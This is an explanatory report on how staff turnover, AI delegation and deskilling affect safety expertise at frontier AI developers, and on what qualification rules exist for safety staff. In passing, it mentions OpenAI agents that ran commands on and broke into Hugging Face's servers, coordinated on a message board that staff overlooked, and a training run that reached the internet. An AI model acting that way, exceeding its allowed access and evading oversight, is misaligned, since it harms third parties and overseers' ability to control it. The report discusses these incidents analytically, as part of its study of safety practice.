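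Public attention is a poor guide to how much expertise a company has lost. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike's resignation post in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mainly to timing, because the public had since turned against data centres. Lichtenberg describes Coxon's warning at length but not Coxon's job, so readers can't tell which task, if any, became harder after Coxon left. Three of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported Coxon's account, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team. If they had also left, Anthropic would have lost far more expertise, regardless of the number of views.

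Only one public estimate covers a developer's whole safety workforce. In August 2024, a former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The estimate does not count the people OpenAI hired afterwards.

### How fast staff move

SignalFire and Zeki Data, a British data company, have tracked technical staff more systematically, though neither separates out safety work. SignalFire's 2025 report gives its retention rates. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

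| Developer | Still there two years after hiring (SignalFire) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Google DeepMind's retention is almost as high as Anthropic's, but it hires far fewer people for each departure. The periods differ, and Zeki found that DeepMind's ratio had fallen from about 12 in 2023. The ratio also depends on how fast a company is growing, so Anthropic's 22 reflects rapid hiring at least as much as loyalty. A company of 1,000 people that loses 50 and hires 1,100 has a ratio of 22, while one that loses 50 and hires 100 has a ratio of 2. Both have lost the same share of their experienced staff, but more than half of the people now working at the first company are new.

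Most people who leave one large developer seem to join another. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI.

Colleagues also tend to leave together. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. The one-in-200 figure for the imaginary team is probably too low, because it is based on the assumption that each person decides independently whether to leave.

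AlphaFold, though not a safety project, is the best-documented example of a team dispersing. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind. The Financial Times had reported in July that DeepMind moved most of the original authors to other work within a year, so counting only resignations would miss much of the change.

### What a departure costs

An experienced evaluator uses a lot of knowledge that she has never written down. She may know which prompts got the best performance from the previous model, which test always gives scores that are too low, and why the team abandoned an approach that a newcomer would try first. She can hand over the prompts in an afternoon, but she probably won't think to mention her doubts about the test until someone asks. Mockus found that customers reported more defects in code that people had recently left, which is consistent with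 this kind of loss.

Dissolving a team can also leave work unfinished, because the team's projects may go to people who already have full workloads. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI finished the Superalignment team's projects, replaced them with better ones or let them lapse.

A reorganisation can also disrupt work when the people doing it stay. Heidecke's departure became public on July 10, 2026, a day before OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. No account connects the two events, and the agents had been using their message board since May. But safety staff were getting a new reporting line in the same weeks that they needed to pass warnings between teams. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, saw the reorganisation as a remedy for poor coordination. He told staff in a memo that models were coming out faster and that the company had "bigger coordination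 challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The reorganisation may help in the long run, but people coordinate less well while they are adjusting to new managers.

But people who change employers take useful methods with them. Leike took his knowledge of alignment research to Anthropic, and Scandinaro could tell OpenAI how a competitor approached similar problems. Someone worried about the whole industry might welcome this, since any developer could produce a dangerous model.

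The argument works best for general skills, such as designing tests that a model can't easily cheat on. It works less well for knowledge of one company's systems, which is useless elsewhere, and for confidential methods, which employees can't legally take with them. In 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two of its employees, accusing them of stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' secrets. Developers can also share methods without anyone changing jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have at times evaluated each other's models before release, according to Goldman (2026) in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

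The effect of a departure also depends on where the person goes. If A, the imaginary team's only biology tester, leaves for a company that already has three, her old employer is left with none. Both companies may still release a model that year. The industry has as much expertise as before, but the chance that a developer misses a biological hazard has gone up.

Documentation and hiring may help a company recover what it loses when people leave, but recovery may be slow or incomplete. Avelino and colleagues found three projects that had already lost their main author. A developer at Homebrew Cask said the project was not in trouble, and credited thorough documentation and colleagues willing to teach newcomers. At Metrics, a tool for measuring how software performs, some problems went unsolved for a long time until a volunteer offered to take over. PocketHub, a phone app for using GitHub,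 became almost inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it. Three projects are too few to show how often recovery succeeds, but they suggest that it can take a while. An AI developer that releases models every few weeks might release several before a replacement for its biology tester is ready.

Hiring has kept up with departures in numbers. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. In some specialities, though, a new recruit may leave a gap at the university or government institute she came from. Companies can also lose knowledge because the staff who stay forget it. A developer on the Clojure programming language told Avelino and colleagues that with old enough code, even the original author has to start afresh. An evaluator who hasn't run a test for two years may be in much the same position.

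### Reducing the dependence on a few people

The most direct remedy is cross-training, in which people learn to do a colleague's task as well as their own. Suppose B, who runs cyber tests, learns to run the biology tests too. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving within two years, the risk of losing everyone who can run the biology tests falls from 20% to 4%. At OpenAI's retention rate, it would fall from 33% to 11%. The protection is weaker if colleagues leave together, and stronger if a manager trains someone else as soon as one of the pair resigns. The team's truck factor would still be four, so a manager who tracked only that number would not see the benefit.

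Cross-training has limits when the missing knowledge takes years to acquire. B could learn to set up the biology tests and run them on time, but she couldn't learn enough virology in a month to notice when the answer key marks a correct answer wrong. The company needs a second biologist for that part of the task, on staff or on call. The aircraft carrier crews described earlier managed constant turnover through training, but most flight-deck jobs require much less training than a doctorate.

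Under paired ownership, two people share responsibility for a task and each regularly does half of the work, which would keep both people's knowledge current. This is better than naming a deputy who has never run the test alone. It is also better than spreading the task across a whole department, because the Microsoft study of Windows linked failures to people who changed a component only occasionally. A developer would need two virologists where one could handle the workload, but the extra cost is small compared with what these companies pay to recruit.

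The open-source developers mentioned documentation most often as a remedy, in 36 answers, compared with 15 for an active community and 10 for automatic tests. These are opinions, not measured effects. An evaluation team would benefit most from recording its judgements, such as why it distrusted a score, because these are the hardest to reconstruct from the code.

Published papers also document what researchers know. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had made its researchers' papers harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some of them. Zeki's researchers think this may have made the company less appealing to people who care about research. If so, more people leave because of the policy, and their colleagues elsewhere can read less of what they knew. DeepMind's staff gave other reasons for the departures, including low morale and the value of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

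Succession plans name who will take over a job and prepare that person in advance. OpenAI has managed this at the top. Heidecke had been at the company for about three years when he replaced Weng, and Saachi Jain had already led safety teams there when she replaced him. It is less clear who took over Jain's earlier work. A company can test its plan by sending the person who runs its biology tests on holiday for two weeks during a practice round of testing. If the tests stop, or if her stand-in misses planted answers that she would normally catch, the company learns of the gap while she is still there to fill it.

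Retention terms are meant to stop people leaving. OpenAI has offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop them joining Sutskever's new company, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). Money alone is probably not enough. In SignalFire's data, Meta had the lowest retention rate and Anthropic the highest, although Anthropic's chief executive was unwilling to match Meta's salary offers. This is weak evidence, because a company may raise its offers when people are already leaving. Bonuses are also unlikely to sway someone like Leike, who resigned because he thought safety had taken second place to products.

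DeepMind has reportedly used contracts that bar some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, during which it keeps paying them but gives them no work. Such a clause delays a rival's gain but doesn't help a team that has lost its evaluator. The company would keep more of the evaluator's knowledge if it used even two of those paid months to have them train a replacement.

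## Can AI tools replace missing expertise, or do they erode it?

An AI developer that can't hire or keep enough specialists can give some of the specialists' work to AI models. This may let a small team do the work of a large one, or it may leave the team unable to notice when a model is wrong. There is evidence for both, and the outcome seems to depend on the task and on how staff use the tools.

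### What developers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives the most detailed figures. In October the company's coding agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It varied widely with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed unaided |
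|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two lowest rates are for safety-critical work, since OpenAI's emergency stop is part of its serving software and a badly built test environment can make a dangerous model look harmless. Much of the work of monitoring a training run is presumably checking that the run hasn't crashed, which is easier than deciding whether an agent is trying to escape.

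OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This method would exclude much safety work, because nobody can look up whether a test missed a dangerous ability. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

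OpenAI also uses models to triage alerts, but there appears to be no public figure for how often they are right, or for how often models succeed at drafting safety documents. The closest is a 69% success rate for communication tasks, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, but that category probably includes routine status updates. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

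Anthropic also relies heavily on its models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

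### The case for substitution

AI tools let a small team run more tests and repeat them more often. Faults as rare as the smaller one in Anthropic's training of Opus 4.6 are impractical to find by hand, but a model could read tens of thousands of training examples overnight and repeat the check after every change to the training code.

The model wouldn't have to be very good at this. Suppose it recognises only half of the faulty examples and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. If it reads 60,000 examples and one in 10,000 is faulty, it will flag three faulty examples and about 600 sound ones, which one person can check in a few days. Somebody still has to know what a faulty example looks like, but the team needs one such person instead of dozens.

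AI tools can also give people abilities they didn't have. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9% of 331 surveyed software developers at Microsoft described using AI for work that had previously been beyond their reach. These are self-reports, and people may overrate work in a field they don't know well.

Medicine has better measurements. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 Norwegian doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. When the seven less experienced doctors used software that marks possible growths on the screen, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. The six experienced doctors did not improve. A Danish trial of the same product, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial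 intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, instead found a significant gain among experts and none among the others. So it isn't safe to assume AI help mainly benefits novices.

When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Three months is too short for anyone to feel the loss of colleagues who train newcomers or remember why a test is unreliable. Agents do not seem to have replaced OpenAI's safety staff, since the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026 through new hires and transfers. Infobae reported that researchers who work on safety monitoring named the ideas they considered central to OpenAI's latest models and told the company that people had come up with all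 of them.

AI tools that speed up development also give safety teams more work to check. If a developer produces new models twice as fast, a safety team whose tools double its output only keeps pace.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers faced a version of this problem when computers began running chemical plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make human operators more important and their jobs harder. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong.

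An operator who has spent months watching a machine run a plant is badly prepared to take over. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also knows less about what the plant has been doing, and has to act when it is behaving strangely.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails, much as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September 2026. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has no good standard for judging them.

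Bainbridge also worried that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators get so little practice.

She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the machine should do it automatically, which supports automatic pauses for training runs. She also warned that operators stop trusting a system if faults planted to keep them alert make it appear to fail more often than it really does. A developer that plants errors in a model's work should therefore tell reviewers afterwards which errors were real.

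### The competence shadow

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with people who take over from a machine. A safety analyst today may instead start from an AI-generated draft, which could limit her thinking even before her skills fade. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a mathematical model of this effect for safety engineering.

Siddique divides an analyst's competence into five dimensions:

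- domain knowledge, meaning how the system works and how failures spread through it
- standards expertise, meaning the relevant rules and approval procedures
- operational experience, gained from investigating real failures
- contextual understanding of how the same fault can be trivial in one setting and deadly in another
- judgement about how likely and how severe a hazard is.

A compliance specialist may know every rule and still not recognise a new kind of failure. Siddique thinks AI is strongest on standards and weakest on experience, context and judgement, which people develop by comparing their predictions with what happens.

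The "shadow" is the set of hazards that an analyst fails to consider because she has seen the AI's list. Siddique describes four causes and gives each an illustrative value. The AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of, so she can still think of only 80% of the possibilities. Checking the AI's list takes up most of her effort, leaving 30% for her own search. She doubts findings that the AI didn't make, and keeps only 70% of them. Managers who have seen the AI finish in minutes cut her time to 60%. Multiplied together, these values leave her with about a tenth of her normal ability to find what the AI missed.

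Suppose the analyst would find 85% of hazards on her own and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first, then:

share found = 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The analyst and the AI together find fewer hazards than the analyst would alone. Siddique compares this with other ways of organising the work:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, analyst reviews | 68% |
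| Analyst does the reasoning, AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Analyst drafts, AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these percentages because they seemed consistent with research on automation, and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The theorems assume that the four effects exist and multiply, so they can't show that real analysts behave this way.

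Some of the numbers also need correcting. Siddique states that letting the AI go first does no harm if it finds at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives about 84%. That is close to the 85% the analyst finds alone, because in this model she adds very little after seeing the AI's draft. The 88% for separate work is based on three analysts, while the 68% for the AI-first arrangement is based on one. With three analysts in both, the AI-first arrangement reaches 73%, so the gap is 15 points, not 20. With one analyst, the formula for separate work gives 84%, slightly less than she would find alone. This can't be right, since adding the AI's list to hers can't remove anything from it.

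Time matters more than the table shows. The 68% figure includes the 40% cut in the analyst's time, but the 90% figure for drafting first does not. If managers made the same cut when she drafts first, that figure would fall to about 67%, and drafting first would have no advantage.

A stronger AI would also change the conclusion. If it found 90% of hazards, the AI-first arrangement would reach 91% and beat the analyst working alone. In one of the studies Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed in an STPA. Today's models are much better than ChatGPT-4, but nobody knows how many hazards they miss at an AI developer.

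The closest real test comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in small programs and had 29 developers, averaging 11 years of programming experience, complete 72 reviews. Some worked unaided, some started from a review by GPT-4, and some started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted fault but presented as automatically generated.

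Developers who received a review looked mostly at the code it flagged, much as Siddique's model assumes. With GPT-4's help, they found more minor faults than developers working unaided, but no more serious ones. They also saved no time, because they had to check the comments against the code. The experiment therefore supports the assumption that attention narrows, but not the large overall loss in Siddique's example. No group reviewed the code before seeing the AI's comments, so the experiment can't show whether that order works better.

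### Experiments on skill loss

The clearest evidence of harm comes from people who are learning something new. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers built two features with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was in debugging, which people need to catch a model's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

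How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who let it write or fix their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had produced, averaged 65% or more. These subgroups had only two to seven members each, and the engineers chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

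In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between output and understanding. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only general hints. The students with the agent produced more accurate code but understood it much less. Novices with the agent wrote code as accurate as that of more skilled students, yet scored lower on questions about it. A manager who saw only the code could not tell which students would be able to find a fault in it.

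AI help may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which participants who had used AI did worse without it on tasks such as mathematics and reading, and were more likely to stop trying. Persistence matters in dangerous-capability testing because an evaluator who abandons a line of prompts too early will report that the model can't do something it can.

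There is less evidence about experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres did without AI during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the patients may have differed between the two periods.

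The doctors in that study still had the AI for other examinations, so it doesn't show what happens once the software is gone. The last phase of Pedersen's Norwegian trial took place after the researchers had removed the software. The experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they used it and 27.2% afterwards, not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in the Polish study.

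### Do the findings apply to experienced safety staff?

Findings about students building a web game may not apply to an evaluator with ten years of experience. She may know enough to recognize a model's wrong answers, and a few months with an assistant may not change her habits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, gives some support for this. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. The study is observational, and people who reach such contests may use AI differently.

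Even experienced safety staff often have to learn new things. The engineers in Anthropic's trial all used the programming language regularly and were beginners only with the library. An experienced evaluator is in a similar position when a new kind of agent arrives and her old methods stop working. If she has an AI assistant design the new tests from the start, she may never learn how they fail.

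These companies also have many recent recruits, who are more like the people in the experiments. In interviews with junior developers for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 accounts described AI answering how-to questions that they would once have put to senior colleagues. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where several teams held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The researchers probably got faster answers, but they lost a chance to hear what an experienced colleague would have mentioned without being asked, and the colleague had one less way to find out what the researchers didn't understand.

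None of this proves that AI is eroding expertise across whole companies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover many people but don't record what they learn. OpenAI's figures are usage data that count the tasks agents finish, so they would not show whether researchers have forgotten how to do those tasks.

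### When each effect is likely to dominate

AI tools can best replace missing expertise when someone can easily check their output. For example, an agent can write a change to OpenAI's emergency stop, and an engineer can test it by triggering the stop and timing it. Even an agent that usually fails at such work is useful if its failures are obvious. A list of hazards for a safety case is harder to check, because a reader can review each item but can't confirm that nothing is missing.

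Checking an AI tool's output also takes expertise. If a model flags virology answers as correct that the answer key marked wrong, a virologist can confirm this in an afternoon, but a machine-learning engineer can only accept or reject the output on trust. The tool lets one virologist cover more tests, but the company still needs her. An executive who approves a release based on an AI-written summary has the same difficulty as the engineer, unless she knows enough to question it.

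Staff are more likely to notice what a model missed if they form a view before seeing its answer. At OpenAI, the colleague who writes the dissent to a safety case could list the hazards she expects before opening a draft that a model helped to write. This takes a few hours, which managers have to protect. Forming a view first isn't practical for people who handle thousands of alerts, but they could judge a random sample, including alerts the model dismissed, before comparing their judgments with the model's classifications.

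People are more likely to lose skills if they never work without AI. A team could run one round of tests a year without AI help, or with an older model, and compare the results with its usual ones. That would keep some skills in use and show which tasks the team can no longer do without its usual tools.

Developers have a particular reason to practise this, because the model their staff rely on may be the one they have to investigate. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 also covered tool use by its most capable models. A responder who had always investigated alerts with one of those models would have had to work without it during an incident.

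## What qualifications do rules require of safety staff?

AI developers largely decide for themselves who is competent to do safety-critical work. By contrast, federal regulations for US nuclear power plants specify who may operate a reactor's controls, how those people must prove their ability, and how many must be on duty. The most detailed staff requirements for AI are in a European code of practice, and they mainly cover the people who test models.

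### Licensed reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses two grades of control-room staff under Part 55 of its regulations. Operators work the controls, and senior operators also direct the operators. Neither grade needs a university degree, and the NRC relies mainly on tests of the job. After the accident at Three Mile Island, it proposed requiring a degree for senior operators, but in 1989 it dropped the idea and encouraged plants to help their operators study instead.

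A candidate first completes the plant's training programme. The plant must base this programme on an analysis of the job and revise it according to how graduates later perform. The candidate then takes an operating test and a written examination, which for operators has 75 questions and a pass mark of 80%. In one part of the operating test, the candidate walks through tasks around the plant with an examiner. In the other, a crew runs a simulator of its own control room while the examiner introduces faults.

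The licence lasts six years, but only active operators may work the controls. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and a full written examination at least every two years. The licence is valid only for the plant named on it, so an operator who moves to another plant must qualify again. This is sensible, since the Michigan surgeons' ratings for one operation were a poor guide to their results in another.

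A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets the minimum crew. A plant with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift while the reactor is running. Filling those four posts around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, so the plant needs about 17 licensed people working 40 hours each, before allowing for training, holidays and illness. Overtime can't make up for a large shortage, because another rule generally limits these staff to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours and 72 hours in any seven days.

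By the same arithmetic, an AI developer that wants one incident responder on duty around the clock needs at least five people. Mentat estimated, without citing a source, that xAI's entire safety staff was two or three people.

Licensed staff also have authority in emergencies. A nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions if it must do so immediately to protect the public, but only with the approval of at least a senior operator. Reactor crews rehearse who makes such a decision. In September 2026, by contrast, staff at OpenAI were unsure whether to stop a training run that had reached the internet.

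Incident responders are the best candidates among AI developers' staff for a similar scheme. A developer could replay the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face and test whether a responder connects the agents' message board with the later outage. Evaluators would be harder to examine, because examiners need questions with known answers. A reactor's controls change little in 20 years, while an exam on how to test AI agents could be out of date within months.

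Even for reactors, the right crew size depends on the design. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small NuScale reactors from one control room, after the company had tested crews on a simulator. Setting a minimum number of responders at an AI developer would require similar trials, because their workload depends on how many alerts the monitoring system produces and how many are false.

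It is hard to know how much safer licensing has made nuclear power, because every US power reactor has licensed operators and researchers have no unlicensed plants for comparison. The operators at Three Mile Island had licences, and after the accident there, the NRC gave simulators a much larger role in training and testing.

### Competence without a licence

Many industries that depend on automatic safety equipment use IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a valve that closes when pressure gets too high. The standard makes each organisation responsible for ensuring that its people are competent, but it doesn't require a licence or a particular degree.

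The first edition covered competence only in an advisory annex, but the 2010 edition made it a requirement. Anyone responsible for a safety function must have training, knowledge, experience and qualifications that suit their duties, and the organisation must document this. The organisation must consider how closely the person is supervised and how relevant their past experience is. It must also set a higher standard where a failure could do more harm or the design is less familiar.

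A fixed qualification can't account for how new a system is. An evaluator with ten years' experience with chatbots would still be qualified when her employer built its first agent that works for days on its own. Under IEC 61508's approach, the agent's novelty would be a reason to reassess her.

The approach also covers people whose job titles don't mention safety, whom a rule only for "safety researchers" would miss. For example, if OpenAI treated its emergency stop as a safety function, it would have to show that the infrastructure engineers who change the stop's cache time are competent to do so.

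The main weakness is that the organisation assesses its own staff. A manager facing a deadline has a reason to judge the available engineer competent. Outside assessors can examine the records, but these may show only that the engineer attended a course.

### Does licensing improve quality?

Economists have found mixed evidence on whether licensing improves the work of dentists, teachers, midwives and tradespeople. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015), reviewed 12 studies of quality and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. It found more consistent evidence that licensing raises prices.

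*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) examined the dental records of new US Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with stricter rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more. *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) found that whether a New York City teacher had a certificate made little difference to how much pupils learned. Pupils' progress varied widely among teachers with the same kind of certificate, and teachers' results in their first two years predicted their later results better than certification did.

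The clearest evidence that licensing can help comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied US states and cities that began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. Many midwives at the time had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could exclude those who didn't know how to prevent infection, or lead them to learn.

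A licence therefore seems most useful where many people in the job lack basic skills. Researchers at frontier developers have already passed demanding interviews, so a general licence would probably exclude few incompetent ones. It might be more useful for contractors who label training data, or for engineers reassigned to safety work they have never done. The SPAR-H figures for reactor operators, though weakly supported, also suggest that the largest gains come from replacing novices.

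Licensing also reduces the number of people who can do a job. This is a bigger problem for AI safety teams than for a trade like plumbing, because few people know both machine learning and virology. A rule that disqualified half of them could leave some developers with nobody to assess the answers to a virology test.

These studies are an imperfect guide to AI because most measure ordinary quality, such as healthy teeth or test scores, rather than rare disasters. Unhappy patients can also change dentists, but the people at risk from a badly tested AI model may never have used it and cannot choose who evaluates it. This strengthens the case for some outside standard, even if a licence is the wrong one.

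### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, but it does not list qualifications for the people who do this. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission, gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter, released in July 2025, the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

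The experts who drafted that chapter said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a company to assign four jobs: overseeing how it handles severe risks, managing those risks, monitoring and supporting that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. In one arrangement that the measure counts as compliance, a board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their risk management and must not also run research or products. Someone such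 as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the system works.

OpenAI was merging safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026. That would fit the arrangement in the Code only if another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, also monitored the risks. But companies may choose a different structure if they can show that it suits them, so the merger alone doesn't breach the Code.

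Measure 8.2 requires the company's leadership to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum number and requires only that the resources be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A company with two biology evaluators and a company with twenty could both claim to meet this standard, and an outsider would need to know their workloads to dispute either claim.

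The Code is more specific about the teams that test models. Under Appendix 3.4, each team has to combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used
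- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

In the earlier virology test example, a team of only machine-learning engineers would lack the required knowledge of the hazard, so the developer would have to add a virologist. However, the required qualifications don't show whether she can spot a correct answer that the answer key marks wrong. A virologist with three years' experience meets the third criterion whether she would find all 25 such answers or only five.

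Other parts of the Code address this problem more directly by regulating the work. Testers must have enough engineering budget to check results for software bugs and for refusals that make the model look less capable. The Code also lists detailed inspection of a model's outputs as one way to show that a test is sound. A team that did this would read the 40 answers marked wrong, but it would still need a good virologist to see what was wrong with the answer key.

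Teams also need enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. At 20 days each, one team assessing biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation in turn would need 80 business days, or 16 weeks. Four teams could finish in four weeks, but the developer would need four sets of specialists at once. Companies don't have to repeat earlier work that still applies to a new model, so small updates take less work. A developer that releases a much more capable model every month would still have overlapping rounds of testing.

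These requirements apply to the full assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the EU market, but not to lighter tests during development. An inexperienced tester could therefore miss an early sign of danger while staff are already using the model inside the company, where OpenAI's recent incidents took place.

The Code has much less to say about other safety-critical staff:

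| Staff | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | Technical and hazard expertise, time, computing power and adequate staffing |
| Security engineers | Background checks for people with access to unreleased weights, training on insider threats, and a team that handles alerts |
| Incident responders | Resources that suit the severity of the incident |
| Safeguards staff | Appropriate resources, but no specific expertise |
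| Executives who approve releases | Clear responsibilities, but no specific expertise |
| Infrastructure engineers and release managers | Background checks if they can access unreleased weights, but no specific expertise |

Background checks may keep out spies, but they don't show whether an engineer understands the emergency stop. Qualified evaluators would also have done little to prevent the worst recent failures. In the Hugging Face breach, staff misjudged an alert and teams didn't share what they had seen with each other. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, is more relevant to those failures. It lists possible signs of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action.

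The AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

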